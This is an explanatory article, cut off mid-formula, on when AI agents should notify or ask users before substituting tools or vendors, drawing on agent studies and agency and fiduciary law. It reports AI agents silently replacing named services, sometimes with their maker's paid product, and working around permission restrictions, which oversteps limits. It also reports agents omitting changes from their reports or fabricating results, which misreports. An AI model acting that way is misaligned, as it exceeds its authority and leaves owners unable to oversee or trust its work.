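# When an AI agent should tell users, or ask them, before changing tools or vendors

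## What counts as changing a tool or vendor

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and services over several steps. To build a web shop or send a batch of email, for example, it has to choose particular programs and often particular companies. Sometimes these differ from the ones the user named or had in mind. The agent can make the change silently, tell the user about it, or ask beforehand, and the people who build and test AI agents need a way to decide which of these a given change calls for. Human agents face much the same problem, for example when a buyer can't get the cloth a client ordered, so this subject uses the legal term *principal* for the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts.

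Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an AI agent to send 400 invoices through a specific email service, but the service is down. The agent's options depend a good deal on how it connects to email services.

### How an AI agent picks and calls a tool

A *tool* is a program that the agent calls, such as a calculator, a database search or a function that sends one email. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the developer lists the available tools and specifies the inputs and outputs of each, and the model determines which to call and when. The model only writes text, so it calls a tool by writing a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Other code, usually the developer's own, runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either requests another tool or stops. Engineers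 call this other code the *harness*, a term also used in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026).

When a developer supplies only a few tools, the model chooses from all of them. Online marketplaces offer thousands, and *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra step in choosing among them. Software first retrieves a short list of tools whose descriptions resemble the request and adds their names and descriptions to the prompt. The model then picks from that list, so the software can exclude an email service before the model chooses.

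### Why the agent ends up with a different one

The most obvious reason to change tools is that one has failed. What happens first depends on the harness. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions a plugin for Google's agent-building kit that retries a failed tool up to three times, whereas OpenAI's kit turns the error into a message for the model. Retrying the same email service changes nothing the owner asked for. Van Duijn and colleagues write that a model that receives the error can call the tool again with corrected arguments, try a different tool, or inform the user.

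*SING* (2026), a paper on how agents search for tools, includes a log of an agent switching tools while finding the straight-line distance between two national parks in Alaska. The agent found the Google Maps server unavailable, so it got the coordinates from OpenStreetMap and calculated the distance itself. Its answer got full marks. Hardly anyone who asks for a distance minds which map it came from, but an agent that switched email services in the same way would be moving money and customer data.

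Models can also turn switching into a rule. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), Mistral Large 4 hit a chance failure while synchronising a database and wrote itself a lesson to go to an alternative tool immediately "rather than stopping or waiting", even if the first tool has the better record. That lesson rules out waiting even when waiting is a perfectly good option, such as when the owner's email service is down for ten minutes.

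A tool may also work but not suit the job. In June 2026 Amplifying, a firm that sells this kind of measurement to software vendors, gave 810 prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Fable 5 model, and reported the results in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. No prompt named a product. Some choices depended on a missing feature. For example, certain hosting platforms cannot hold open the traditional connection for sending mail, which favours Resend, a newer email service. Price also mattered, and the model cited a generous free tier when it recommended one analytics product. In another run it wrote its own login code because Supabase, the obvious product, needed an account and keys that only a human could create.

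When an agent is denied permission, the model gets an error message, much like when a tool fails, but someone may have restricted access on purpose. *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, lets the developer choose in advance how the agent responds. In "Ask" mode, the agent asks the user for permission. In "Skip" mode, it suggests a way to work around the resource or asks how to proceed. An agent that works around the restriction on its own may be showing what Lim and Neo call "overeagerness" in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which is pursuing the user's goal through actions beyond what a reasonable user would expect.

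Then there is plain habit. Blankenstein and colleagues gathered ten groups of five interchangeable tools and put 100 requests to each group, rotating the order of the list. If a model chose tool $i$ out of $K$ equivalents with frequency $P_i$, they scored its bias as

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|,$$

which is zero for an even spread and, with five tools, 0.8 for a model that always takes the same one. The seven models they tested, all old by now, averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. A close match between the wording of the request and the wording of a tool's description was the best predictor of the choice. Small edits to a description moved it, and extra training on text about one provider strengthened the preference for that provider. None of this fully accounted for the pattern.

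Newer models have defaults too. In Amplifying's runs, Fable 5 chose Resend first in 52% of the email answers and never put SendGrid first, though it mentioned SendGrid in 55% of them. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same prompts, and their top choices matched in only 7 of 12 categories. An owner who picks an AI agent has therefore partly picked an email service. The defaults may be good ones. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, concede that they cannot tell from their survey whether a product is better or just appears more often in the training data.

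A model's default choice of product is a substitution if it overrides a choice already in front of the model, but not if the user had no product in mind. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) documented such substitutions in models from 2024. The researchers gave seven models code that already used a particular service and asked for a routine job such as debugging or translation into Java. In 2% of about 571,000 responses, the model replaced the service with another provider's. The study grew out of a case one of the researchers had run into, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked to fix a bug, replaced a free speech-recognition tool with Google's paid one. (Google also makes Gemini, which raises a possible *conflict of interest*, a situation in which the agent, its maker or a vendor gains from a choice made for the user.) In a follow-up test, 87% of participants did not notice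 such changes and accepted the code.

### Tools and vendors

A *vendor* is a firm that gets money, data or a contract out of the choice. Many tools have a vendor, but many do not. When an agent swaps one free library (ready-made code that a program imports) for another, no firm is paid or receives customer data. The swap can still matter because, as Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, every outside library brings licence obligations, exposure to attack and upkeep. They add that a coding agent may import a library without mentioning it in its reply. Their paper is a plan for an experiment, so it has no figures yet on how often that happens.

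Versions matter as well. In *YUL* (2026), coding agents that were free to choose sometimes declared outdated releases of a library. When software blocked the outdated version and reported the newest one, Claude Code running Opus 5.5 ended up with the newest version in 39 of 42 runs.

Taking on a vendor used to require a person at a sign-up page, as in the Supabase case, but agents can increasingly do it themselves. In April Cloudflare (2026), which sells web hosting and domain names, announced that AI agents can open an account with it, start a paid subscription and buy a domain, under a scheme it designed with the payment company Stripe. A human must accept the terms of service, and by default the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Stripe's manual covers more than 60 providers, including several email services. It lists an option to accept a provider's terms without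 a prompt, so the human's acceptance may be only a setting that somebody switched on earlier. The same command connects the user's existing account with a provider or creates a new one. For the invoices, the command to connect an old vendor and the command to sign up with a new one could therefore be identical apart from the vendor's name.

### Three changes and four responses

A *substitution* is the use of a tool, service or vendor other than the one the user named, approved or would expect. The invoice job allows small ones and large ones:

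- Variant A: the agent waits for the named service to recover and sends everything through it, but lays out the invoices with a different formatting library, equivalent to the one in the firm's script.
- Variant B: the agent sends the invoices through another email service, where the firm already has an account. The price is somewhat higher, and the firm can cancel at any time.
- Variant C: the agent opens an account with a vendor the firm has never dealt with and uploads the customer list.

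In each variant, the agent could substitute silently and report only that 400 invoices went out. It could substitute and give *notice*, telling the user about the substitution without waiting for an answer. It could ask the user a *question* and wait for the answer before substituting. Or it could stop, leave the job unfinished, and report which step failed.

An agent that asks before switching should aim for *informed consent*, which is agreement given after disclosure of the facts that would reasonably affect the decision. If the agent asks "The service is down, shall I use another?" and the owner says yes, the owner has agreed to something like variant B and has not been told about an upload to a stranger. Questions also delay the work, and the delay should be weighed against the harm of a wrong guess. AI agents do ask questions unprompted. In the 2,430 responses that Ong and Vikati collected,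 agents asked for clarification in 136 and requested permission in 68 where the researchers had expected a product choice.

An agent that works around a failed tool and presents the result as complete has not abstained under the grading rules of *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act. *When Tools Fail* (2026) uses a test prompt that tells the agent different combinations of tools may do the job, and requires it to stop and name the failed step if no combination works. That prompt sets no limit on price or on who receives data, so it would allow both variants B and C.

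Making up a result is a different fault from silently substituting a tool or vendor. An agent that reports sending 400 invoices when it sent none has told the owner something false. After a silent substitution, the customers do have their invoices, and the report is true but incomplete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) relies on a similar contrast between open failures, which people can recover from later, and silent fabrications, which give them nothing to act on.

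The owner can also give *standing permission*, which is advance consent to a class of substitutions within stated limits, such as "use either of our two email services if the difference is under $20". This forms part of the agent's *scope of autonomy*, the agreed limits on its sub-goals, tools, spending and data access, and the points at which it must pause. A spending cap covers only one of these, so it does not stop the agent from sending a customer list to a free account. The cap may also apply to each provider separately, as Stripe's does, so an agent with a $100 limit and three providers can spend $300.

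### What makes a substitution consequential

A *consequential substitution* changes cost, quality, data recipients, legal commitments or reversibility enough that the user would want a say in it or a record of it. Two measurements depend on this threshold. The *disclosure rate* is the share of consequential substitutions that the AI agent reports to the user, and the *needless-notice rate* is the share of inconsequential ones that it reports or asks about.

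Seven things can push a substitution over the line, and the invoice job has an instance of each:

| | A: different formatting library | B: second service, existing account | C: new vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No change | Somewhat more for the batch | New charges, perhaps a monthly plan |
| Data recipients | Nobody new | A firm that already handles some of the data | A stranger gets the whole customer list |
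| Quality | Same page, unless a font or a total shifts | Mail may come from an address customers don't know | As in B, and a brand-new sender may land in spam |
| Legal terms | The library's licence | A contract the firm already has | A new contract, including terms on personal data |
| Lock-in | Next to none | Little | A new account, keys and templates to maintain |
| Reversibility | Minutes to change back | The firm can cancel, but cannot unsend the mail | The firm can close the account, but the vendor may keep a copy of the list |
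| Explicit instruction | The named service still sends the invoices | Another service sends them | Another service sends them |

Quality is the hardest of these for an agent to judge, because a replacement can run without errors and still do something slightly different. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, a study of which agent decisions a user ought to check, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 500 changes to working software that altered its documented behaviour but still passed every existing test. In one of their research cases, a fallback after a failure changed how an experiment set its random numbers. The library in Variant A can be called "equivalent" only if somebody has compared the invoices it produces with those from the original.

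Lock-in depends partly on how the agent builds. Amplifying counted 163 cases in which Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using a product, and 53 of those cases included a named product that could take over later. Accounts are harder to undo, because a provider that a user has connected through Stripe's scheme stays authorised until the user removes it. A switch can also be hard to reverse for reasons unrelated to the new vendor. If the first email service had accepted half the batch before it went down, it may send those messages when it recovers, and 200 customers would get two invoices.

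An explicit instruction can make even a cheap and harmless change matter. The owner may have named the service out of habit, or because the accountant's software reads its delivery records, and the agent can't tell which from the name alone. (Lawyers would ask about the agent's *actual authority*, which depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wants done, given the principal's words and conduct.) Plain wording helps. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on a set of prompts weighted toward troublesome cases, the models replaced the named service in 25% to 39% of responses, depending on the model. With an added instruction to keep the named service, they replaced it in 3% to 15%.

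## What an agent is authorised to change under agency law

Suppose the owner had given the invoice job to a human bookkeeper, who switched to another email service during the outage. If the owner objected, a court would already have rules for deciding who was in the right. American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law. It isn't a statute, but DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, describes it and its two predecessors as significant forces for agreement between the states, so the answer should depend little on where the firm is. (Deborah DeMott, a law professor, was the Restatement's chief drafter.)

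The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must work for the principal's benefit and not its own. An agent can also change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract that the principal must honour. DeMott's *Disloyal Agents* (2007) points out that garage mechanics and architects make decisions for their clients but lack this power, so the common law does not count them as agents. Agency law is therefore most relevant to variant C, where the bookkeeper signs up with a new vendor, and barely relevant to variant A, where the bookkeeper only lays out the invoices with a different formatting library.

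### What the owner's words covered

Under Section 2.01, an agent's actual authority depends on what it reasonably believes when it acts. Section 2.02 adds acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", since nobody can list every step in advance. Open Casebook, a library of free law-school texts, gives the example of someone who has to repair a car's brakes. That person hardly needs express permission to use a half-inch socket, but has no permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering brake parts falls somewhere in between.

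Variant A is like the half-inch socket example. The owner wants 400 correct, legible invoices, and choosing a library to lay them out is part of producing them.

Variant B, the switch to a second service where the firm already has an account, is harder. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a manager who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The postal service would charge $75, UPS $100 and FedEx $150. The assistant picks FedEx, and Desai and Riedl think this was probably within the assistant's authority, because the job was urgent and the manager gave no direction. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) write that if the manager names a courier, the assistant cannot choose another, and if the manager sets a limit of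 $100, an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. The invoice instruction names a service, so the bookkeeper would normally lack authority for variant B.

The word "normally" matters because an agent has to read instructions sensibly as well as literally. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes a comment to section 2.02 under which the agent must infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants, and adds that this can sometimes mean departing from explicit instructions. If the owner wrote "these have to go out today, use the usual service", the deadline may be the real objective and the service a description of routine. The bookkeeper could then argue for variant B, but the argument would be weak if the owner was at the next desk and a one-line question would have settled the matter.

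Another comment to section 2.02 makes it relevant whether the principal knew of similar actions in the past and didn't object. If last month's report mentioned the second email service and the owner didn't object, the bookkeeper has better grounds for using it again. If the report said only that the invoices had gone out, the bookkeeper's grounds are no better, because the owner can't go along with a switch without knowing about it. An agent that reports small changes can therefore gain wider authority over time.

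Using the vendor the principal named is usually safe, but an agent can lose the authority to do so. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the named email service announces a data breach on the morning the invoices are due, a bookkeeper who uploads the customer list there anyway may be acting without authority, even though the instruction named that service.

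### Obeying, and paying for disobedience

Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions, and good intentions are no defence. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, an article on how principals approve unauthorised acts afterwards, an agent who oversteps by mistake is still in breach, and she suspects that many agents who overstep are mistaken. Variant A complies with both duties. If every invoice goes out on time for $12 more in variant B, the bookkeeper has still disobeyed, but the owner would struggle to show much of a loss. Variant C is also disobedience, and is more expensive because it may leave the firm with a monthly bill.

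The firm may have to pay that bill. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, an outsider can hold the principal to a deal if the principal's words or actions led the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. If the firm gave the bookkeeper a job title and a company card, the new vendor could have good reason to believe the bookkeeper had authority. A private instruction to use only the old service would not protect the firm if the vendor didn't know about it. The firm would owe the vendor and have a claim against the bookkeeper.

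A principal can also give new instructions halfway through a job. If the bookkeeper asks "The service is down, what should I do?" and the owner answers "wait until tomorrow", the bookkeeper has to wait, even if switching looks clearly better.

### Why the duty to inform is wider than the duty to ask

Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows the principal would wish to have, or that are material to the agent's duties. This duty applies whether or not the agent exceeded its authority, so an agent may have to tell the principal about an action it was authorised to take.

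Suppose that in variant B the owner has given standing permission to use either of the firm's two email services. The bookkeeper doesn't need to ask. But 400 customers are about to get a bill from an address they don't recognise, and some will ring to check whether it is a fraud. The bookkeeper should tell the owner before the calls start, because any owner would want to know.

The duty to ask is narrower. Kolt says only that an agent can in some circumstances become obliged to seek clarification, and notes that a principal who has to answer questions all day gets little out of delegating. The rules apply to the invoices roughly as follows. Variant A needs neither a question nor a notice, unless the new library changes a total or something else the owner would care about. Variant B needs a notice if the owner has already permitted it and a question if not. Variant C needs a question beforehand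 and probably a notice afterwards, since the owner will want the account details and the final price.

An agent must also tell the principal about its own breaches, according to Kolt, and it is the agent who has to show that it disclosed enough. So a bookkeeper who wrongly switched services on Monday still has a duty to own up on Tuesday. A record of what the bookkeeper told the owner, and when, would be valuable in any later dispute. (The law is stricter still if the bookkeeper took a commission from the new vendor.)

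### Handing over the work and the data

A change of vendor can mean giving part of the job to someone else. Section 3.15 covers *subagents*, people an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. An agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

An email company may not be a subagent. According to the Restatement's comments, which Kolt quotes, it can be unclear whether someone is a subagent or just a service provider. A company that transmits whatever it receives looks like a service provider. On that reading, section 3.15 doesn't apply to variants A and B, and the bookkeeper's problem in variant C is signing a contract without permission rather than appointing a subagent. It would be different if the bookkeeper hired a billing company that sends the invoices and also negotiates with customers who pay late,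 because that company would be dealing with customers on the firm's behalf. If it bullied one of them, the bookkeeper would be responsible to the owner for it.

Section 8.05 bars an agent from using or communicating the principal's confidential information only when the agent does so "for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party". In variant C, the bookkeeper uploads the customer list to send the owner's invoices, which is the owner's purpose. The upload may therefore comply with section 8.05 and still breach section 8.09, because nobody authorised it. If the new vendor's terms let it use the list for its own marketing, the upload may also breach section 8.05, because the bookkeeper has arguably handed over the list for a third party's purposes. The same test applies to variant B, where the second service already holds some of the data on terms the firm has accepted, but variant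 A does not send the data anywhere new.

Someone designing an AI agent should probably not copy section 8.05 as it stands, because a rule against sharing data for the wrong purpose would allow most of the uploads that users would object to. The rule about authority would prevent more of them.

### When the owner can't be reached

Under a comment to section 3.15 that Kolt quotes, an agent may appoint a subagent without permission in "emergencies and other unforeseen circumstances" if the agent cannot feasibly communicate with the principal and needs to act to protect the principal's interests.

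The comment is about subagents, but it is also a sensible test for other changes. Most invoice runs would fail it. If the email service is down overnight and the owner is asleep, the invoices can go out in the morning and the firm loses almost nothing. But if a large customer rejects any invoice that arrives after midnight, and the owner is on a long flight, the bookkeeper has a decent case for variant B, at least for that customer's invoice. The case for variant C is much weaker, because the firm can't take the customer list back from the new vendor if the owner disapproves after landing.

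The word "feasible" is hard to apply to contacting the owner of an AI agent, because the agent can try a service, fail and connect to a replacement within seconds. Almost no owner can reply that fast, but an owner who replies slowly shouldn't be treated as unreachable. The test should be whether the owner can answer before waiting does real damage.

### Approval afterwards

An owner who finds out about an unauthorised switch can still approve it, which lawyers call *ratification*. The law then treats the switch as if the agent had been authorised when it made it. Section 4.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", according to *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, a case note on the American Law Institute's website.

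Ratification substitutes later consent for the consent that was missing, so the principal has to know the material facts. An owner who has never heard of the new vendor can't consent to it. DeMott observes that ratification needs more precise consent than ordinary authority does. An owner can authorise many kinds of later deals by telling a bookkeeper in advance to "handle the billing", but approval of a past unauthorised act has to be about that act.

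DeMott illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without the client's permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then claimed and received $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court would not accept that without investigating the facts further, because the papers he signed included no notice that taking the fund's money would approve the settlement.

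An owner who reads "400 invoices sent" and replies "great, thanks" is in a similar position. The reply approves sending the invoices, but not opening a new account or uploading a customer list, because the report mentioned neither. To get variant C ratified, the bookkeeper would have to name the vendor and say what it costs, what the firm has signed and what data the vendor now holds. Variant A leaves nothing to ratify, and for variant B it is probably enough to say, "I used our other service because the usual one was down, and it cost $12 more."

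A principal can ratify an agent's act by conduct as well as by words. Harris's *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* lists three ways in which a principal who knows the material facts can be bound: approving what the agent did, trying to take advantage of it, or waiting too long to object. Because all three require knowledge, the time for objecting should not start until the owner knows those facts. California's courts take the same view of ratification by conduct, according to the notes to the state's jury instructions in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*. They also don't let a principal accept only part of a transaction, so an owner who knowingly takes the benefit of variant C can't refuse the new vendor's charges.

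Approval after the fact is also weaker evidence of satisfaction than it looks. DeMott points out that a principal may ratify an agent's act only because the alternative is worse, so the law tends to limit how far ratification relieves the agent of liability. An owner might keep the new email account because customers are already replying to it. Users' later reactions can mislead anyone judging an AI agent for the same reason, and also because users react to what the report told them.

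### Software is not an agent in law

None of these duties binds an AI agent. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a student textbook on agency that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. Under a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, programs are instruments of the people who use them, not agents. Kolt notes that the comment includes the words "at present" and relies on a single article, and that several scholars disagree. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, for instance, think the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous. But Kolt accepts that the apparent consensus is against them.

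If a bookkeeper opens an account without permission, the bookkeeper has breached a duty and the owner can make a claim against them. The owner has no such claim against an AI agent, because it breaches no duty by opening the account. If the agent is merely the owner's instrument, the sign-up may count as the owner's own act.

That leaves the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, which offers it as a product. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as ordinary software terms do, and they doubt that product liability will be robust for software. So when an AI agent does a bookkeeper's work, there may be no one who owes the duty that every human bookkeeper owes.

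A company can be an agent even though its software can't. In her account of fiduciary principles, DeMott explains that the label the parties choose doesn't determine whether one is the other's agent, and that a disclaimer of fiduciary duties fails if the rest of the agreement sets up an agency. A company that promises to run a firm's billing, takes the firm's instructions and can sign contracts in the firm's name looks a lot like an agent, whatever its terms of service call it. The AI agent would then be the company's tool, and the company would owe the firm an agent's duties. This is an argument, not settled law, and a carefully drafted contract could weaken it. Auction houses are agents of the people who consign art to them, yet their contracts let them consult experts even when a consignor explicitly objects. A billing company could similarly reserve the right to change email vendors in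 a clause that few customers would read.

One ruling stops a deployer from blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a customer he could get a discount that the airline did not offer. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But the claim came from a customer on the other side of the deal, so the case doesn't much help an owner whose own AI agent has switched vendors, since that owner is the user of the software.

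Ratification has a similar gap. The American Law Institute reports a case in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that companies could not ratify an unlawful text message from a marketing firm that was not acting as their agent. If software is never an agent, an owner who approves variant C afterwards may be bound by the contract, but on a ground other than ratification.

### What survives the transfer

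Kolt's paper and the two by Desai and Riedl all treat agency law as a source of questions and standards, and none proposes simply applying it to software. They disagree about whether software is harder or easier to control than a person.

Kolt thinks an AI agent is harder to control than a human one. Pay and penalties give it no reason to behave, because it has no money of its own to protect, and it works too fast for people to monitor easily. The duty to inform is also hard to apply, because it covers what an agent knows or should know, and nobody is sure how to establish what an AI agent "knows". Desai and Riedl think software is easier to control. They write that engineers can require a program to report information "with little room to disobey", whereas a human agent has plenty of room. A spending limit in code can also stop an agent before it spends the money, which the threat of a lawsuit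 may not do.

Desai and Riedl have the stronger argument about the bare fact of a substitution. The harness runs every tool call, so it can record that the invoices went through a different vendor whether or not the model mentions it. This also resolves much of the puzzle about knowledge, because the log contains both the failed call and the new vendor's name. But a log of 300 calls doesn't adequately notify the owner. Section 8.11 depends on which facts this particular owner would want, and identifying them takes judgment. Desai and Riedl also rely on the protections of online shopping, such as returns and reversed card payments. Those protections work for their example of a phonograph bought from the wrong seller, but they don't help with a customer list sent to the wrong vendor.

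In both papers, "disclosure" mostly means telling the seller that it is dealing with an AI agent, or on whose behalf the agent is acting. The duty to tell the user gets less attention, although the 2026 paper calls for research into when an AI agent should clarify the job at the start and when it should ask for confirmation before acting. It cites Operator, an early AI agent that OpenAI designed to ask before any significant or irreversible step. Operator bought a reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, and the reporter says it didn't ask first. Kolt addresses the duty to the user more directly, and suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, which should make them more likely to ask.

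Some critics, several of them cited in Kolt's notes, would drop the analogy altogether. Shawn Bayern argues that agency law needlessly complicates the law's response when an algorithm does something unexpected. Matthew Oliver points out that engineers could design software to protect its own resources so that penalties would work, but this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Simon Chesterman's objection poses the biggest problem for applying agency law to substitutions. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so treating software as an agent would help least when the software had gone furthest astray, as in Variant C. Desai and Riedl similarly worry that companies would use their "agents" to shield themselves from liability.

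These are good reasons for courts not to treat an AI agent as a bookkeeper, but much weaker reasons for a designer not to. The rules on authority and information describe what people have come to expect from someone who acts for them, and an AI agent can meet those expectations without being liable for anything. A human assistant who is about to spend $150 against a $100 limit knows they may have to pay the other $50. Software lacks that deterrent, so someone has to build the restraint in.

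Desai and Riedl note that in March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users and concealed that it was doing so. Amazon's claim rested on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The case suggests that the owner's permission may not be enough for variant C, because the new vendor may be entitled to refuse the AI agent access. It doesn't settle when an AI agent can commit its user to a purchase, because the dispute was about access to Amazon's site.

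## When the agent's maker or a vendor gains from the change

Suppose the new email vendor in variant C pays $100 to anyone who brings it a customer, and the bookkeeper keeps the money. The owner approved the new account in advance, the price is fair and the invoices go out on time. The bookkeeper has still breached a duty, because an agent owes the principal loyalty as well as obedience.

### What loyalty requires

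Section 8.01 of the Restatement sets out a general duty of loyalty that covers everything connected with the job, and later sections add narrower rules.

Section 8.02 forbids an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with its work for the principal. The $100 is such a benefit. The rule applies even if the principal loses nothing, so the bookkeeper can't defend the fee by showing that the vendor was the cheapest.

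Under Section 8.03, an agent may not deal with the principal "as or on behalf of an adverse party", meaning the other side of the transaction, even when no outsider pays the agent. Suppose the bookkeeper owns the second email service in variant B. The bookkeeper receives no referral fee, but is both choosing a seller for the owner and acting as the seller. A bookkeeper who sells subscriptions for that service at weekends has the same conflict.

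The principal can consent to either arrangement under section 8.06. For the consent to be valid, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose all material facts that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. It can leave out facts that the principal already knows or has asked not to hear. The consent must also cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. An owner could agree in advance to let the bookkeeper keep referral fees of up to $100 from email vendors. A clause allowing "any benefit from any partner" is probably not specific enough.

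Consent to a conflict of interest is separate from authority to switch. An owner who says "yes, open the account" without hearing about the fee has authorised the account but hasn't consented to the fee. The general duty to inform would probably require the bookkeeper to mention the fee, but under section 8.06 the bookkeeper also can't keep the fee without disclosing it.

### Why a good substitute still needs disclosure

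English law is at least as strict. 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) summarises *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*, in which the UK Supreme Court held that a fiduciary must account for an unauthorised profit even if the principal would have agreed to it had they been asked. A fiduciary who acted in good faith and benefited the client is still liable, according to Mondaq's *Fiduciary duty and profits*. David Wilde, a law academic at the University of Reading, questions the court's approach to causation and at least part of the outcome.

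Even a bookkeeper who really did find the best vendor should disclose the fee. The owner usually can't tell whether the vendor was the best without repeating the comparison, and knowing about the fee would give the owner a reason to repeat it. The bookkeeper's sincere opinion doesn't help much, because people with $100 at stake can talk themselves into believing a vendor is the best. The owner may also be paying the fee indirectly, since a vendor that can spend $100 on a referral could have offered a $100 discount.

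In *Rukhadze*, Lord Briggs said these rules are a deterrent, meant to stop people who owe loyalty from being "tempted by human frailty", as quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits*. With an AI agent, the conflict of interest to look for is usually the company's. A referral fee can't tempt a language model in the same way, but it can tempt the people who train and deploy the model, and they can shift its choices for every user at once.

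### Whether the company owes loyalty at all

The rules above bind only fiduciaries, and a company that helps a customer choose a service may not be one. The leading recent case is the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), which decided three claims about car loans. In each, a car dealer arranged the customer's loan, and the lender paid the dealer a commission. The customers either heard nothing about the commission or learned only that the dealer might receive one, with no amount stated.

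The Court of Appeal had found for the customers, but the Supreme Court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries. A fiduciary has to undertake, expressly or by conduct, to set its own interests aside, and these dealers never did. They were plainly trying to sell cars, and arranging the loan was part of the sale. They also had no power to sign anything for the customer. Neither a customer's trust or dependence nor an offer to find the best deal was enough to create a fiduciary duty. The bribery claims failed too, because civil bribery requires a payment to a fiduciary.

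Barling and Batchelor (2025) report in *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Rules on Fiduciaries, Bribery and Disclosure* that the court compared the dealer to a wine waiter, who gives advice at arm's length. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the court also compared the dealer to a search engine, which is uncomfortably close to an AI assistant. In an email thread involving Neil Foster, one writer objects that professional fiduciaries also work for their fees, so calling a relationship "arm's length" assumes the answer, but still thinks the result was right.

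One of the customers, Mr Johnson, won on a different ground, under the Consumer Credit Act, which lets a court reopen a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the commission on his loan was 55% of the total charge for credit. His documents described a "select panel of lenders" but didn't mention that one lender had a right of first refusal. He hadn't read them, but the court doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read them, and the relevant statements weren't prominent. The lender had to pay him the commission with interest. So a hidden tie can cost a company money even when it owes no duty of loyalty.

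An energy broker is a useful contrast to the car dealers. In the UK Supreme Court case *Expert Tooling and Automation Limited v Engie Power Limited*, a manufacturer used a broker to negotiate its electricity contracts and sometimes to sign them. The manufacturer paid the broker nothing, but the supplier, Engie, paid the broker a commission and added it to the unit price of the electricity. The manufacturer knew about the commission but not its size. It lost in the lower courts, but after *Hopcraft* the two sides agreed that its appeal should succeed, and the court made the order on 9 January 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court allows appeal in landmark energy commission case*.

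The parties agreed to the order, so it does not settle how many other brokers are fiduciaries. Legal Futures' *Supreme Court boosts consumer firms eyeing business energy claims* quotes Engie's solicitors, who expect most claims to fail because the customer paid the broker nothing and the broker never promised to put its own interests aside. Neil Stockdale, a solicitor on the claimants' side, expects courts to look at how the broker presented itself during the sale.

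A free AI shopping assistant that shows offers from partners resembles the car dealer. An agent that opens accounts and accepts terms for a firm, and whose maker advertises it as working only for the customer, is much more like the energy broker. A company that wants users to rely on its agent's loyalty should promise that loyalty explicitly, because a court may not require it otherwise.

If the company is a fiduciary, it must also disclose enough detail. Barling and Batchelor explain that the court required disclosure of all material facts but let the circumstances determine what is material. If a commission is a normal size for the trade, disclosing that it exists may be enough. If it is unusually large, the customer needs to know the amount or how to calculate it. There is no such norm yet for payments to the makers of AI agents, so stating the amount would be safer.

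### How far models' choices are from neutral

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models favour the companies behind them. The researchers wrote 20 programming jobs that need an outside service, such as storing files or turning speech into text. Several large providers offer comparable products for each job. The researchers gave the jobs to ten models with ties to Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and to three models with no known tie.

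The three unaffiliated models are there because a model might choose Amazon's storage simply because Amazon's storage is popular. For each model $m$, the researchers calculated

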